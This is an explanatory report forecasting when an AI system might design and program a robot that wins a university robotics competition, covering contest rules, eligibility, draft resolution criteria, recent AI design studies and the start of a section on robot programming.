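# Forecasting when AI will design and program a robot that wins a university robotics competition

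## The milestone, the contests and what would count as a win

In a university robotics competition, students design, build and program robots to perform a set task. Organisers publish the task and the rules weeks or months before the event, where a tournament or a series of timed runs decides the winner. Past robots have climbed ladders, sorted golf balls by colour and fought each other in a plexiglass box.

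To reach the milestone, an AI system must choose a robot's shape, its parts and how they fit together, and write the program that runs it. The robot must then beat the student teams. In the loosest version of the claim, people may still assemble the robot, as long as they make none of the decisions.

The nearest experiment so far is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, which gave AI systems a stock of real parts and a set of obstacles. The researchers built 135 robots by hand to the AI's designs and ran them on physical courses with the AI's programs unchanged. The milestone is modelled on this division of labour, but the robots in *RoboBuilder* crossed ramps, walls and gaps alone, with no opponent on the course and no student teams to compete against.

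Any forecast depends heavily on the wording of the claim, because "university robotics competition" covers very different events. In the University of Maryland's *Rapid-Prototype Robot Competition* (2026), pairs of students build a one-motor robot that crosses a small bridge, timed with a stopwatch. In August 2026 a team from the University of Hong Kong won an international title, which HKU (2026) credits to a club of 40 students and a year of work. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do today may still name dates years apart if they have different competitions in mind.

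### Terms

The AI systems in the MIT experiment were coding agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the results and try again. They can design hardware as well as software because code can describe a physical part. The MIT agents used CadQuery, a code library for producing three-dimensional shapes, to write their computer-aided design (CAD), the digital geometry from which printers, laser cutters and milling machines make parts.

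A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot would move before anyone builds it. A simulated iteration is one cycle of changing a design and testing it in a simulator. A physical iteration is one cycle of building or changing the real robot, testing it and learning from the result. Physical iterations are far slower because, as Nehme and colleagues point out, a software test finishes in seconds, while a real test of a robot takes hours.

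In a driven match, a person steers the robot by remote control, while in an autonomous match the robot runs on its own program from the start signal. Some contests put a driven robot and an autonomous one on the field together.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast question is resolved as yes or no. Whoever poses the question fixes them at the start, so that any disagreement between forecasters is about the future and not about what the question means.

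### Four kinds of contest

The smallest of the four is a class contest at the University of Illinois. Gruev's *Ant-weight, 3D Printed Battlebots Competition* calls for four to eight teams to make entirely 3D-printed fighting robots that weigh under two pounds (0.9 kg). Two robots meet in a ten-foot-square arena for two minutes and try to disable each other, and first place in the bracket earns $1,000. A student drives each robot from a computer. Instructors, fellow students, alumni and people from industry judge the fights on agility, control and damage. These criteria leave some room for opinion, and the judges would know which robot was the AI's, which could influence their scores.

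This looks like the easiest contest for an AI to win because it has so few opponents, but the electronics are demanding. Every robot needs a custom circuit board with a microcontroller (the small computer that runs the robot), a radio, sensors and an H-bridge (the circuit that lets the microcontroller run a motor in either direction). The robot also has to stream live video and distance readings to the driver's screen, with a target video delay of under 150 milliseconds. Teams can build their own speed controller for the weapon motor instead of including the camera. The MIT agents worked with ready-made motors, receivers and a battery box, and never had to lay out a circuit board.

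MIT's undergraduate course 2.007, Design and Manufacturing, ends in a much larger contest. Chu (2016), in *MIT student robots battle it out, revolutionary-style*, reported that 153 robots competed that year and 32 reached the final evening. Each student has one semester and starts with a kit of plastic, metal, wood, wheels, motors and a small Arduino circuit board, which keeps differences in budget small. The 2016 robots competed head to head on an American Revolution-themed course, scoring by hanging lanterns on a steeple, pushing tea off a ship or climbing a steep hill. Some students drove their robots, others relied on a program, and a few built machines to block or flip the opponent. The winning robot was autonomous and scored by climbing the hill.

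VEX Robotics, a maker of robot kits, sets a new game every year, and college teams play it in their own league, VEX U. In *Robotics 3*, the blogger aadishv quotes the organisers' figure of more than 300 VEX U teams, which compete in local tournaments and at a world championship. Students drive the robots for much of a VEX U match. VEX Robotics describes VEX AI, a separate contest, as "4 Robots, 2 Minutes, 0 Drivers". Each team brings two robots that have to work together. Teams may print or machine their own parts, add custom electronics and use as many motors as they like.

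The Robotics Education & Competition Foundation (RECF), a non-profit, long organised these contests with VEX. According to RECF's *VEX AI Robotics Competition*, registration for the 2023–24 season cost $200 a team, with the positioning and vision hardware sold separately. Sign-up opened in October, qualifying events ran from November to April, and the championship was in June. High school teams may also enter, so the winner of VEX AI may have beaten high school teams as well as university ones. The 2025 champions were a university team. According to UT Austin (2025), they designed their robots in CAD, built many prototypes, and used lidar (laser range-finding) to track the robots' position on the field. They won the final in a deciding third match.

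ABU Robocon is the hardest of the four. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union has held it since 2002. The 2026 edition, in Hong Kong on 23 August, drew university teams from 15 countries and regions. ABU Robocon (2025) published the rules eleven months before the event. They allow one team from each country or region and two from the host, so most entrants have to win a domestic contest to qualify.

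A Robocon team brings two robots with a combined weight of at most 50 kg. Robot 1 may have a driver, but Robot 2 must run automatically once the game starts. In three minutes the pair assembles a weapon from a staff and a spearhead, collects marked blocks from a "forest" of platforms up to 600 mm high, and places the blocks on a tic-tac-toe rack. The opposing pair does the same simultaneously, and its Robot 1 can use assembled weapons to knock blocks out of the rack. Robot 2 must not take a fake block that the opponents have put among the real ones, and Robot 2 can fill the top row only while Robot 1 lifts it. The robots may not exchange radio signals during the game. Under ABU Robocon's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), they may signal each other only with a single light, a printed marker or semaphore, and the message may change no more than once a second.

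The organisers limit size, voltage and air pressure as well as weight, but not spending. The winning team from Hong Kong was on its third generation of Robot 1, and HKU also credits the victory to extensive training of the human operators.

The number of teams in a contest is a poor guide to how hard it is to win. In June 2026 the American Society for Engineering Education held a national college contest for autonomous robots that collect and sort foam golf balls. Cedarville University was the only team to finish all four official runs, and only one other team finished any. Cedarville's robot had completed its first successful scoring run three days earlier, according to The Clermont Sun's *Batavia Student and Cedarville Robotics Team Win National Engineering Design Competition* (2026). Against opponents like these, building a robot that works every time is nearly enough to win.

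Some university robotics competitions would not count toward the milestone, because an AI could do well in them without designing a robot that beats student-designed robots in matches. *University of Seoul team wins Autonomous Robot Manipulation Challenge at RoboCup 2026* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the challenge drew about 50 teams, five of which reached a final on a commercial robot arm. Those teams competed on software and did not design a robot. MassRobotics offers university students a $10,000 prize in a contest that ends in live demonstrations to investors and industry leaders instead of matches.

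### The work, and who does it

Entering any of the four contests involves roughly the same steps, and in Robocon each one is a large job. Teams start by reading the rules, and they have to keep up with changes all season. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the Robocon organisers published seven sets of answers to teams' questions, and in February they reversed an earlier answer and banned vacuum grippers. Teams then need a strategy. A block earns 80 points in the top row of the rack and 30 in the bottom row, but three in a column or diagonal win the game outright, so a team has to decide whether to play for points or try for the quick win.

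The concept is the general kind of machine that could carry out the strategy, such as a legged or wheeled one for climbing the platforms. Detailed design then specifies every part in CAD, within a starting size of 800 mm in each dimension for Robot 2. Electronics covers circuits, wiring, sensors and batteries, and purchasing means finding parts that fit the design and arrive in time. Fabrication and assembly turn the drawings into a machine. Programming and testing follow, and the team usually has to revise the drawings several times. Drivers, in contests that have them, need practice, and repairs continue until the last match. HKU (2026) lists prototyping, computer-controlled machining, circuit-board fabrication and control programming among the skills its students learn from a Robocon season.

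The milestone has three versions, which differ in how much of this work people still do. In the people-as-hands version, AI makes every design and programming decision, and people only follow its instructions to build, repair and, where the contest requires it, drive the robot. The driverless version is the same except that nobody drives during matches. The fully automated version is also driverless, and machines make, assemble and repair the robot.

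| Step | People-as-hands | Driverless | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | AI | AI | AI |
| Strategy | AI | AI | AI |
| Concept | AI | AI | AI |
| Detailed design | AI | AI | AI |
| Electronics | AI designs, people solder | AI designs, people solder | AI designs, machines solder |
| Purchasing | AI chooses, people order | AI chooses, people order | AI chooses and orders |
| Fabrication | People, from the AI's files | People, from the AI's files | Machines |
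| Assembly | People, from the AI's instructions | People, from the AI's instructions | Machines |
| Programming | AI | AI | AI |
| Testing | AI plans and interprets, people run the robot | AI plans and interprets, people run the robot | AI and machines |
| Driving | A person, as instructed, where the contest requires it | The robot's own program | The robot's own program |
| Repair | AI diagnoses, people fix | AI diagnoses, people fix | AI diagnoses, machines fix |

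In a workshop, the first column is hard to enforce. A builder who notices a loose joint and adds a brace has made a design decision, perhaps without realising it. Nehme and colleagues dealt with this by building each design from instructions generated from it and by not editing the program. Driving is harder to police because a driver can't look up written instructions while an opponent is attacking. Some of the credit for a win with a driven robot therefore belongs to the driver's reflexes and judgement. This problem doesn't arise in VEX AI, and it could be avoided in Robocon, where the rules allow Robot 1 to run automatically too.

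### Whether an AI entry would be eligible

Student contests exist to teach students, and RECF, a major organiser, forbids what the milestone requires. Under its *Student-Centered Policy*, which applies to university teams as well as schools, students should make all decisions about the machine, the code and the play, and should do the designing, building and programming themselves. RECF classes using a language model to create or improve competition code as "not student-centered", along with AI help with match strategy or with the engineering notebook, the design record that judges read. Teams that do not follow the policy lose their eligibility.

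RECF can also call teams to interviews at championships, where students must explain how they developed the robot and show, without help, that they can program at the level of their code. Students in a people-as-hands entry could not pass honestly, because they would have made none of the decisions. A VEX forum thread, *Using AI to make notebook paragraphs concise*, quotes a similar competition rule, EN4, which covers both notebooks and program code.

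VEX Robotics and RECF split in May 2026, so which body's rules apply in the 2026–27 season depends on the event. *2026 important updates* (Ermenc and Ermenc, 2026) reproduces letters in which VEX strips RECF of any authority over VEX competitions and the Global Robotics & Science Foundation introduces itself as the new official partner. RECF announced its own season. The split does not clearly make AI entries more likely to be allowed. VEX's summary of the new season's rules for school teams still requires that all work represent the skill level of the students on the team, and VEX U has traditionally built on the school rules.

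Robocon is more open to AI help, at least on paper, because its 2026 rulebook has no clause on it. A team must consist of three students and an instructor from one institution, with up to three more students as pit crew, and postgraduates may not take part. Three undergraduates could enter an AI-designed robot without breaking these eligibility rules. They could also keep using a coding agent during the tournament, since ABU Robocon lets teams change Robot 2's code before each game. However, the organisers can disqualify a team for intentional acts outside "the spirit of fair play", and they and the judges decide anything the rulebook doesn't cover. A team that openly enters an AI-designed robot would therefore be wise to get a ruling first.

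Robots in class contests are coursework, and at Maryland the competition counts for half of the project grade. An instructor might welcome an AI-designed robot as a guest entry, but could hardly grade it as a student's own work.

For these reasons, an AI entry may be able to compete only as an exhibition, playing the students' robots under the contest's rules but outside the official standings. If so, the answer to a forecast question that required an official title would depend as much on the organisers' willingness to change their rules as on AI's ability.

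### Draft resolution criteria

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* says a milestone should be clear, easy to evaluate and closed to degenerate solutions, which meet a test's wording but not its purpose. Here, a sponsor could pick a contest with three entrants, copy last year's champion or let an engineer quietly correct the AI's drawings. The draft below is for the people-as-hands version.

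1. The question names the contest and the year before the AI starts work. Entrants in that contest must design and build their own robots, and matches or measured scores on a real field must decide the winner.
2. At least twelve student-designed robots pass inspection and score in official play.
3. The AI starts no earlier than the day on which the student teams receive the rules, and its robot meets the same limits on size, weight and cost as theirs.
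4. The AI makes every decision about strategy, design, electronics, parts and code. People may give it the rules, measurements, photographs, videos and plain reports of what happened. They may not suggest solutions or choose among its proposals.
5. People may order parts, run machines, assemble, repair and drive, always on the AI's instructions. They may refuse an unsafe instruction, and the log must record the refusal.
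6. The team carries out no more than 30 physical iterations before the event. Simulated iterations have no limit.
7. The AI may use commercial components, public code libraries and ideas from older robots, with credit. It may not use a complete robot design, or a complete program, that someone else made for the same game.
8. Within 30 days of the event the sponsor publishes the full exchange between people and AI, the design files, every version of the code, and video of the physical tests.
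9. The sponsor announces each AI entry publicly before its event, so that losses are on record as well as wins.
10. The robot takes first place under the contest's own scoring. An exhibition entry counts if the organisers inspect it like any other robot and it plays a full tournament schedule against the same opponents. A single friendly match against the champion does not count.

Choosing different numbers would change the question. A minimum of twelve robots excludes the Illinois contest and admits 2.007, VEX U and Robocon. It does not guard against a field like Cedarville's, where few of the opposing robots worked. No simple threshold measures the quality of the opposition, which is a good reason to name the contest in advance and let forecasters look at its past results.

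The cap of thirty physical iterations allows two a week over a fifteen-week semester. Student teams have no such cap, and strong ones rebuild their robots many times. The cap is meant to stop a rich sponsor from winning by sheer number of builds while the AI contributes little more than persistence. A cap of five would require much more engineering judgement from the AI.

The third criterion is adapted from an earlier market on the prediction site Manifold, which asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. That market required the AI to have the same time limit and judging rules as the human contestants, and no advance access to the problems. In robotics the problem is the game itself, so it is fair for the AI to start on the day the rules come out.

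Ready-made designs are the hardest thing to write a rule for. RECF lets student teams start from a complete robot that VEX or RECF has published, if they then modify it, and asks them to credit ideas from elsewhere. In an official ruling, Lonsinger (2025) announced stricter wording on behalf of both VEX and RECF and condemned the unauthorised spread and illegal use of robot designs. A language model may have seen thousands of published robots in training, and nobody could tell from a log of its work which of them it is drawing on. An independent engineer would have to compare the finished design with the robots that other teams had already revealed for that season's game.

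The driverless version can use the wording of Tsinghua University's *RCC2026 Rules Manual* (2026) with little change. After the start signal, nobody may touch the robot except to stop it in an emergency. The manual also bans remote control, keyboard and gesture commands, and "hidden human labeling", which would include a person secretly telling the robot what its camera is looking at. The fully automated version needs one more rule, that people may only load raw materials and bought components into the machines and carry the finished robot to the field.

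As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a forecast of this exact question on Manifold, the forecasting site Metaculus or the discussion forum LessWrong. The closest question is Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece*, a market on when a humanoid robot will assemble a large new Lego set from the printed manual. It concerns assembly from someone else's design, and in the people-as-hands version of the milestone, people do the assembly.

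## Designing the machine

Mechanical design starts with a contest's rules and ends with drawings that a workshop can build from. Along the way, the designer decides what the robot has to do, what kind of machine could do it, and which parts, joints and gears that machine needs. AI agents can now do all of this for a small robot that has one task. They do much worse when the robot has several tasks, as most contest robots do.

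### From the rules to a parts list

A designer first turns the rules into a list of things the machine must be able to do and sets a numerical requirement for each. For example, a Robocon team that wants the top-row points needs a Robot 1 that can lift Robot 2, and the force required depends on Robot 2's weight. The two robots share one weight limit, so each kilogram added to Robot 2 increases the load Robot 1 must lift and leaves a kilogram less for Robot 1's own motors and frame.

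The designer then chooses a concept. A forklift, a scissor lift or a winch could each raise the other robot, and the designer compares them using sketches and rough calculations before making detailed drawings. Changing the concept later usually means throwing away most of those drawings.

The concept then has to become specific parts and joints. Some joints hold parts rigidly and others let them turn or slide, but all have to withstand the loads on them. Nehme and colleagues at first assumed that a friction pin in their kit could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but a bench test measured about 4.5. In their first real builds, long frames sagged and joints pulled apart.

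Gears match a motor to its load. A gear train that triples the torque, or turning force, cuts the speed to a third. Mass affects every other choice. A heavier robot needs stronger motors and a bigger battery, which add more mass, so designers usually repeat the calculation several times.

### A worked example: driving up a ramp

Suppose a robot weighs 0.5 kg, has wheels with a radius of 3 cm, and must climb a 20° ramp. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of

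mg sin θ = 0.5 × 9.81 × sin 20° ≈ 1.7 N.

The wheels need a torque of 1.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.05 N m to overcome that force. One of the motors in the MIT kit turns at 390 revolutions per minute with no load and stalls at 0.18 N m. A motor like this slows roughly in proportion to its load. Climbing the ramp takes 28% of the stall torque, so the motor runs at about 72% of its no-load speed, or 280 revolutions per minute. If we ignore friction in the gears, the robot climbs at almost 0.9 m/s.

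The motor is strong enough, but the tyres may slip. When Nehme and colleagues tilted a course board with their example car on it, the car began to slide at 23°, so the tyres can push with at most tan 23° ≈ 0.42 times the force pressing them against the board. If the motor drives all four wheels, the limit is 0.42 × 0.5 × 9.81 × cos 20° ≈ 1.9 N, which is just enough. If it drives only the rear wheels, they must carry at least 87% of the robot's weight or they will spin.

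No motor could get this robot up a ramp steeper than 23°. Extra weight would not help, because it increases the pull of gravity and the grip of the tyres equally. The designer would need grippier tyres or another way of climbing. The same car slid at only 15° in a second orientation, and with that little grip the robot would fail to climb even the 20° ramp.

Gearing matters when the robot is heavier. At 2 kg, the robot would need 0.2 N m of torque, more than the motor can supply. A 3:1 reduction cuts the load on the motor to 0.067 N m but slows the climb to about 0.26 m/s. If the time limit is tight, a lighter frame may be better.

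A current language model can do this arithmetic easily. Thinking to check the grip as well as the motor is harder, and so is getting a friction figure that holds for the tyres and board actually used.

### Earlier automated design

People have been trying to automate these decisions for decades. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) connected an evolutionary program to a 3D printer, by their account for the first time. The program began with 200 empty designs. It added, altered and removed bars, motors and artificial neurons at random, and favoured the designs that moved farthest in simulation. After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers printed three of the winning designs and snapped in the motors by hand. One robot crawled as far as the simulation had predicted. The other two covered less than 40% of the predicted distance because their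 limbs slipped.

Language models were first used in robot design to give advice. Stella, Della Santina and Hughes (2023), in *Can Large Language Models design a Robot?*, asked ChatGPT for ideas and chose among its suggestions until they had a specification for a crop-harvesting gripper. They then finished the CAD, corrected the code and built the gripper themselves. They expected people to remain mainly in charge of the technical work for the foreseeable future. By late 2026, the agents in the MIT experiment were choosing the parts and writing both the CAD and the program.

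In the best-known result of 2023, a program designed a walking robot on a laptop in under 30 seconds, without using a language model (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient automatic design of robots*). ZDNET's *Instant evolution* gives the time as 26 seconds. The program starts with a random soft body full of holes and air-driven muscles. Its simulator calculates how each hole and muscle affects walking speed, so the program can adjust all of them at once to make the robot faster. It needed to simulate only ten designs. The researchers cast the final design in silicone, and the robot walked between guide rails on a surface dusted with cornstarch, driven by an outside air supply. The program optimised only walking speed. Matthews and colleagues describe designing for several behaviours, and for reliability and safety as well as speed, as an unsolved problem.

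Other projects gave AI part of a machine to improve. *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, by Kim, Wang and Rus, describes a jumping robot for which people designed the basic machine and marked the regions that a generative model could reshape. MIT presented the work to the public in *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* (2025). With new links, the robot jumped 41% higher. With a new foot, it landed upright 88% of the time, up from 4%. The motor sat beside the robot and drove it through a cable, so the model did not have to fit it into the design. *RobotDesignGPT* (2026) covers more of the job, generating a complete jointed model from text and pictures, but leaves the optimisation to other software.

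### A test with an open choice of machine

In most of these projects, people chose the kind of machine before the computer started. Nehme and colleagues left that choice open. Their agents could use 132 types of part from a stock of about 3,000 pieces, including beams, axles, gears, chains, wheels, motors and battery boxes. The researchers roughly estimate that 25 pieces from this stock can be assembled in 10^68 ways, and the median passing robot has 114 pieces.

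The four agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each attempted ten obstacles once at each of three levels of difficulty, for a total of 120 tasks across the four agents. An agent had up to 30 simulations per task. To pass, the robot had to reach the goal within the time limit and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do so from a normal start, from a start 1 mm off centre, and with its commands 50 milliseconds late. If the agent failed, it got 30 more simulations and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part of its own design.

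The agents had a lot of help. They received documents on the parts, useful mechanisms and the rules for connecting pieces. Software rejected designs with overlapping parts or badly spaced gears, and a design review blocked robots whose axles could slide out. An agent in a student contest would have to write these checks itself or do without them.

The agents passed 98% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2 and 48% at level 3, counting second attempts. Opus 5.5 passed 24 of its 30 tasks, the two GPT models passed 23 each, and Sonnet 5.5 passed 16. These results are from simulation. About two thirds of the passing designs also crossed the obstacle when built. The table shows how many of the four agents passed each obstacle.

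| Obstacle | What it tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge | Driving straight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap with a drop | Spanning and landing | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap | Spanning | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Seesaw | Balance and timing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Steps | Climbing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rope | Gripping and hanging | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Bumps | Ground clearance | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wall | Climbing | 4 | 2 | 1 |
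| U-turn on a tilted plate | Turning on a slope | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ramp | Grip and torque | 4 | 0 | 2 |

All four agents failed the ramp at level 2, even with a printed part. Opus 5.5 later found a design that could cross it, when the researchers asked for the fastest possible robot and allowed another 50 simulations.

To test whether blind search could match the agents, the researchers gave the same parts, simulator and budget to random search and to a genetic algorithm, which makes new designs from the best earlier ones. Neither passed any task. With ten times the budget on the easy obstacles, they succeeded in three runs out of 20. Their robots rolled on wheels or treads and never used the arms, legs and cord grippers that some obstacles require. Nehme and colleagues do not claim these are the strongest possible search methods, so the comparison mainly shows how much the agents gain from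 knowing some engineering.

That knowledge was not enough by itself. When each language model had to submit a single design without a simulator or any checks, the best passed two of 30 tasks.

Some of the agents' machines were unusual. They had whegs, which are wheels with legs in place of a rim, or they hung from the cord like cable cars, walked, or rolled on large printed hoops. One used a spoked wheel to vault the wall. Most were more ordinary, and of the 120 final designs, 87 ran on wheels and eight on treads. The wheeled designs passed 79% of their tasks, while those with legs, arms or rotors passed 44%, partly because the agents tried them on tasks where wheels would not work. Nehme and colleagues call the unusual mechanisms inventions, but they measured novelty against designs produced by blind search, and robotics researchers were building whegs long before these models existed. Novelty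 hardly matters in a contest, since a team wins by picking a mechanism that suits the game.

Agents rarely abandoned a concept once they had picked it, and only 4% of the changes between one simulation and the next replaced the concept. Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed with its first concept in 57% of its runs, compared with 25% for Sonnet 5.5. Much of its lead seems to come from choosing better first concepts.

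The printed part had a modest effect. The agents failed 43 tasks at the first attempt and solved nine of them once they could print, six of these at level 3. Some of this gain may have come from the 30 extra simulations that accompanied the part. No agent received the simulations without it, so the two effects can't be separated. The researchers had also used a test print to find hole and stud sizes that fit the other pieces. In a contest workshop, the agent would have to work out such tolerances itself.

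Student contests often limit a robot's weight, and the agents were good at reducing it. When asked to lighten a design that had passed, they typically cut its mass by 30% to 48%. On the easy bridge, all four produced similar compact cars weighing 166 to 176 grams. The researchers did not build these lighter versions, so some may be too flimsy to survive a real run.

### One robot for every task

Contest robots usually need several abilities at once. In the nearest equivalent in *RoboBuilder*, each agent had 300 simulations to design one robot for all ten obstacles at the easiest level. The robot could run a different program on each obstacle, but its hardware could not change. The agents had already passed nine or ten of these obstacles with separate robots, but none of the robots they designed for all ten crossed more than six.

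| Agent | Separate robots | One robot | One robot, work split among specialists (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The obstacles require conflicting designs. The bumps need a body high off the ground, the bridge needs wheels close together, the wall needs a long reach, and the rope needs a light chassis that hangs from above. A tall, narrow robot, for instance, tips over more easily on a surface that tilts sideways. It tips when the tangent of the tilt exceeds half the distance between its left and right wheels divided by the height of its centre of mass. With wheels 100 mm apart and a centre of mass 60 mm up, the robot tips at about 40°. Moving the wheels to 60 mm apart for the bridge and raising the centre of mass to 90 mm for the bumps reduces that angle to about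 18°, which could ruin the U-turn on the tilted plate.

It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the agents. In this task they had to print the robot's entire structure, whereas the single-obstacle robots used ready-made beams and bricks, so the tasks differed in more than the number of obstacles. The robots could also control at most four motor outputs. The researchers did not ask human engineers to try the same task, and perhaps no robot made under these rules could cross all ten obstacles.

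Dividing the work helped three of the four agents. Ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and posted limits for the others, such as a maximum width. Another agent then merged their designs into one robot. With this method, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each produced a robot that crossed seven obstacles. The GPT-6 Astra specialists could cross nine with separate robots, but the merged robot could no longer cross the rope or make the U-turn.

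This gain is less certain than the drop from ten obstacles to six. Seven was the best result among several arrangements, each tried once and only in simulation, and Nehme and colleagues regard a difference of one obstacle as noise. With their first version of the specialist team, Opus 5.5 fell from five obstacles to two.

A contest robot that must collect, score, climb and defend faces similar conflicts. Picking objects up from the floor requires a wide, low opening at the front. Scoring on a high rack requires an arm or a lift, which puts weight higher up. A climbing robot should be light, but a defending robot should be heavy enough that opponents cannot push it aside. Student teams often deal with these conflicts by using moving parts, such as an arm that folds down before the robot climbs. Each of these mechanisms needs its own motor, wiring and space. VEX AI does not limit the number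 of motors, so its robots can use more such mechanisms than the MIT robots could, but the extra parts can get in each other's way.

Teams can also build robots that do fewer things, as the hill-climbing winner of 2.007 did, and in VEX AI and Robocon they can divide the functions between two robots. If one good mechanism can win a contest, the agents' encouraging results on separate obstacles are the better guide. Robocon is closer to the ten-obstacle task, because even with the work divided, Robot 2 has to climb, choose and place blocks, and fit on Robot 1's lift. Judging by the MIT results, a robot designed by a current agent for Robocon would probably do some of these things well and fail at others.

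### Writing the requirements down first

A designer can keep conflicting demands in view by writing them as equations before choosing any parts. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, had GPT-5.5 write such equations for a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line. Each equation or inequality states a condition that a workable design must meet. One requires the motor's revolutions per second times the wheel's circumference to be at least the target speed. A human designer corrects the list and adds measured values. A solver, a program that searches systematically for combinations that meet every condition, then picks the parts. The finished list for the line follower has 61 conditions, and the solver applies them to about 20 trillion possible combinations of parts.

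For comparison, GPT-5.5 also chose parts directly from the same catalogues, 15 times for each robot. The researchers could not confirm that any of the 30 designs would work. Twenty-three broke at least one condition, and the other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked the data needed to check the design.

This result is weaker evidence against direct design than it looks, because the researchers judged the designs by their own list of conditions, and another engineer's list might have given different verdicts. An expert who modelled the line follower independently came up with a rather different set. Of the 69 best designs under the expert's model, only 29 clearly satisfied the model written with GPT-5.5. Of the 34 best designs under that model, only 7 clearly satisfied the expert's. The models differed most on the battery, where the expert counted all of its listed energy and the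 other model counted only part. Some of the 30 rejected designs might therefore have worked. GPT-5.5 also had no solver when it chose parts directly, whereas a coding agent could write or install one.

The method relies on a person to review the equations, which the people-as-hands version of the milestone would not allow. The review mattered, because 19 of the 43 designs that an early version of the line-follower model rated best broke conditions in the final version.

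Nehme and colleagues tried a related approach without a human reviewer. In their ten-obstacle task, agents wrote measurable requirements, such as ground clearance and reach, and software simulated only the designs that met them. Opus 5.5 produced 88 designs that met all its own requirements, but 67 failed in simulation, mostly by getting stuck. The agent could check its designs against its list reliably enough, but the list was missing requirements that mattered.

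### CAD and electronics

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar weakness in AI-written CAD. It gave 30 language models the names and pictures of 200 objects, ranging from Lego models and furniture to a robotic arm. The language models had to assemble each object from existing or new parts, then specify its joints, materials and order of assembly. The best models now produce sound shapes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored above 80 out of 100 on all three measures of soundness, which were whether the parts connect, whether they collide and whether the object is stable.

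The models did much worse on moving parts. In the paper's results table, the highest scores are 43 for joints and motion and 22 for whether the object would operate in simulation, both from Claude Opus 5. The paper's text gives somewhat higher best scores, just over 50 and in the mid-30s. On either set of figures, the models were far less reliable at designing a machine that works than at drawing one that looks convincing.

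Giving models a description of the object's functions raised the operating score by 12 points on average. Extra rounds of revision improved results by only about 2%. The feedback in those rounds consisted of pictures and a list of faults such as collisions. The agents in the MIT experiment may have gained more from revising because they could watch their robots attempt the task. A contest's rules provide part of the functional description by stating what the robot must achieve, but the designer must still work out which parts and movements this requires.

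*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems can discover how to build something when the obvious way fails. The systems controlled a simulated robot arm that stacked blocks into given shapes. One task is a T made of three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. The upper cubes fall off unless the builder first turns the bottom cube by 45°, so that its longer diagonal supports them both. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept repeating the obvious approach and concluded that the structure was impossible. The best agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks, but none solved more than two of the 27 hard ones. The test does not involve designing a robot, and the models it used (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) are now old. It is still relevant because a new contest game often rewards the team that finds an unexpected trick.

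None of these tests covered circuit board design. Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-5.5 select batteries, motors and speed controllers, but it did not have to design a board. Many of the quadcopters that GPT-5.5 directly put together failed to meet the power requirements of the motors and their controllers. The lack of evidence on board design matters for the Illinois contest, which involves custom boards, but much less for 2.007.

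None of the four studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026, and Nehme and colleagues ran their agents at medium reasoning effort. Newer models would probably do better, though perhaps not at everything. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 for giving objects the right working shape, compared with 49 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models scored 19 on whether the finished object would operate.

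## Programming the robot

Coding agents can do much of the programming for an existing robot within minutes, including connecting to its sensors and writing code to drive it and detect a ball. They are much less reliable when the robot has to make quick, precise corrections. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which an agent was asked to design a robot, choose its sensors and write a program that uses them.

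### What contest software does

Teams usually write contest software in layers. The lowest layer, motor control, adjusts the power to a motor many times a second to reach a target such as a wheel speed or an arm angle.

The layer above estimates the robot's position. The simplest method, dead reckoning, counts wheel turns and adds up the movements. Small errors accumulate, and a shove from another robot can ruin the estimate. Better systems also compare a lidar scan with a map of the field. Monte Carlo localisation, for example, keeps many guesses about the robot's position and discards those that don't fit the scan.

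Further layers recognise game pieces, plan a path around obstacles and choose what to do next, such as collecting another piece or blocking an opponent. When a person drives the robot, they do most of this by eye, so the software mainly needs motor control and a driver's interface, which turns joystick movements into motor commands and may show live video.

A robot can play a match even if these layers are crude. *Adversarial Strategic Games and Robotic Design*, by Tabor, Berry and Gilgenbach, describes what it says was the first fully autonomous VEX competition robot, built by the robotics club at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) for the 2016 VEX U season. The robot used dead reckoning, treated every cluster of lidar points as a game piece and always went for the nearest one. It also classed almost two thirds of its own side as unsafe to enter without a complex manoeuvre. It played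 for the full two minutes, helped by a wall across the field that kept the opponent away. Tabor and colleagues thought it needed significant work to play as well as even an inexperienced human.

### Open-loop and closed-loop control

An open-loop program runs a fixed, timed list of motor commands without using sensor readings. To drive 2 m at 0.5 m/s, it runs the motors for four seconds. If a weak battery makes the robot 5% slower, it covers 0.475 × 4 = 1.9 m and stops 10 cm short. The program can't detect the error, so the next movement starts from the wrong place.

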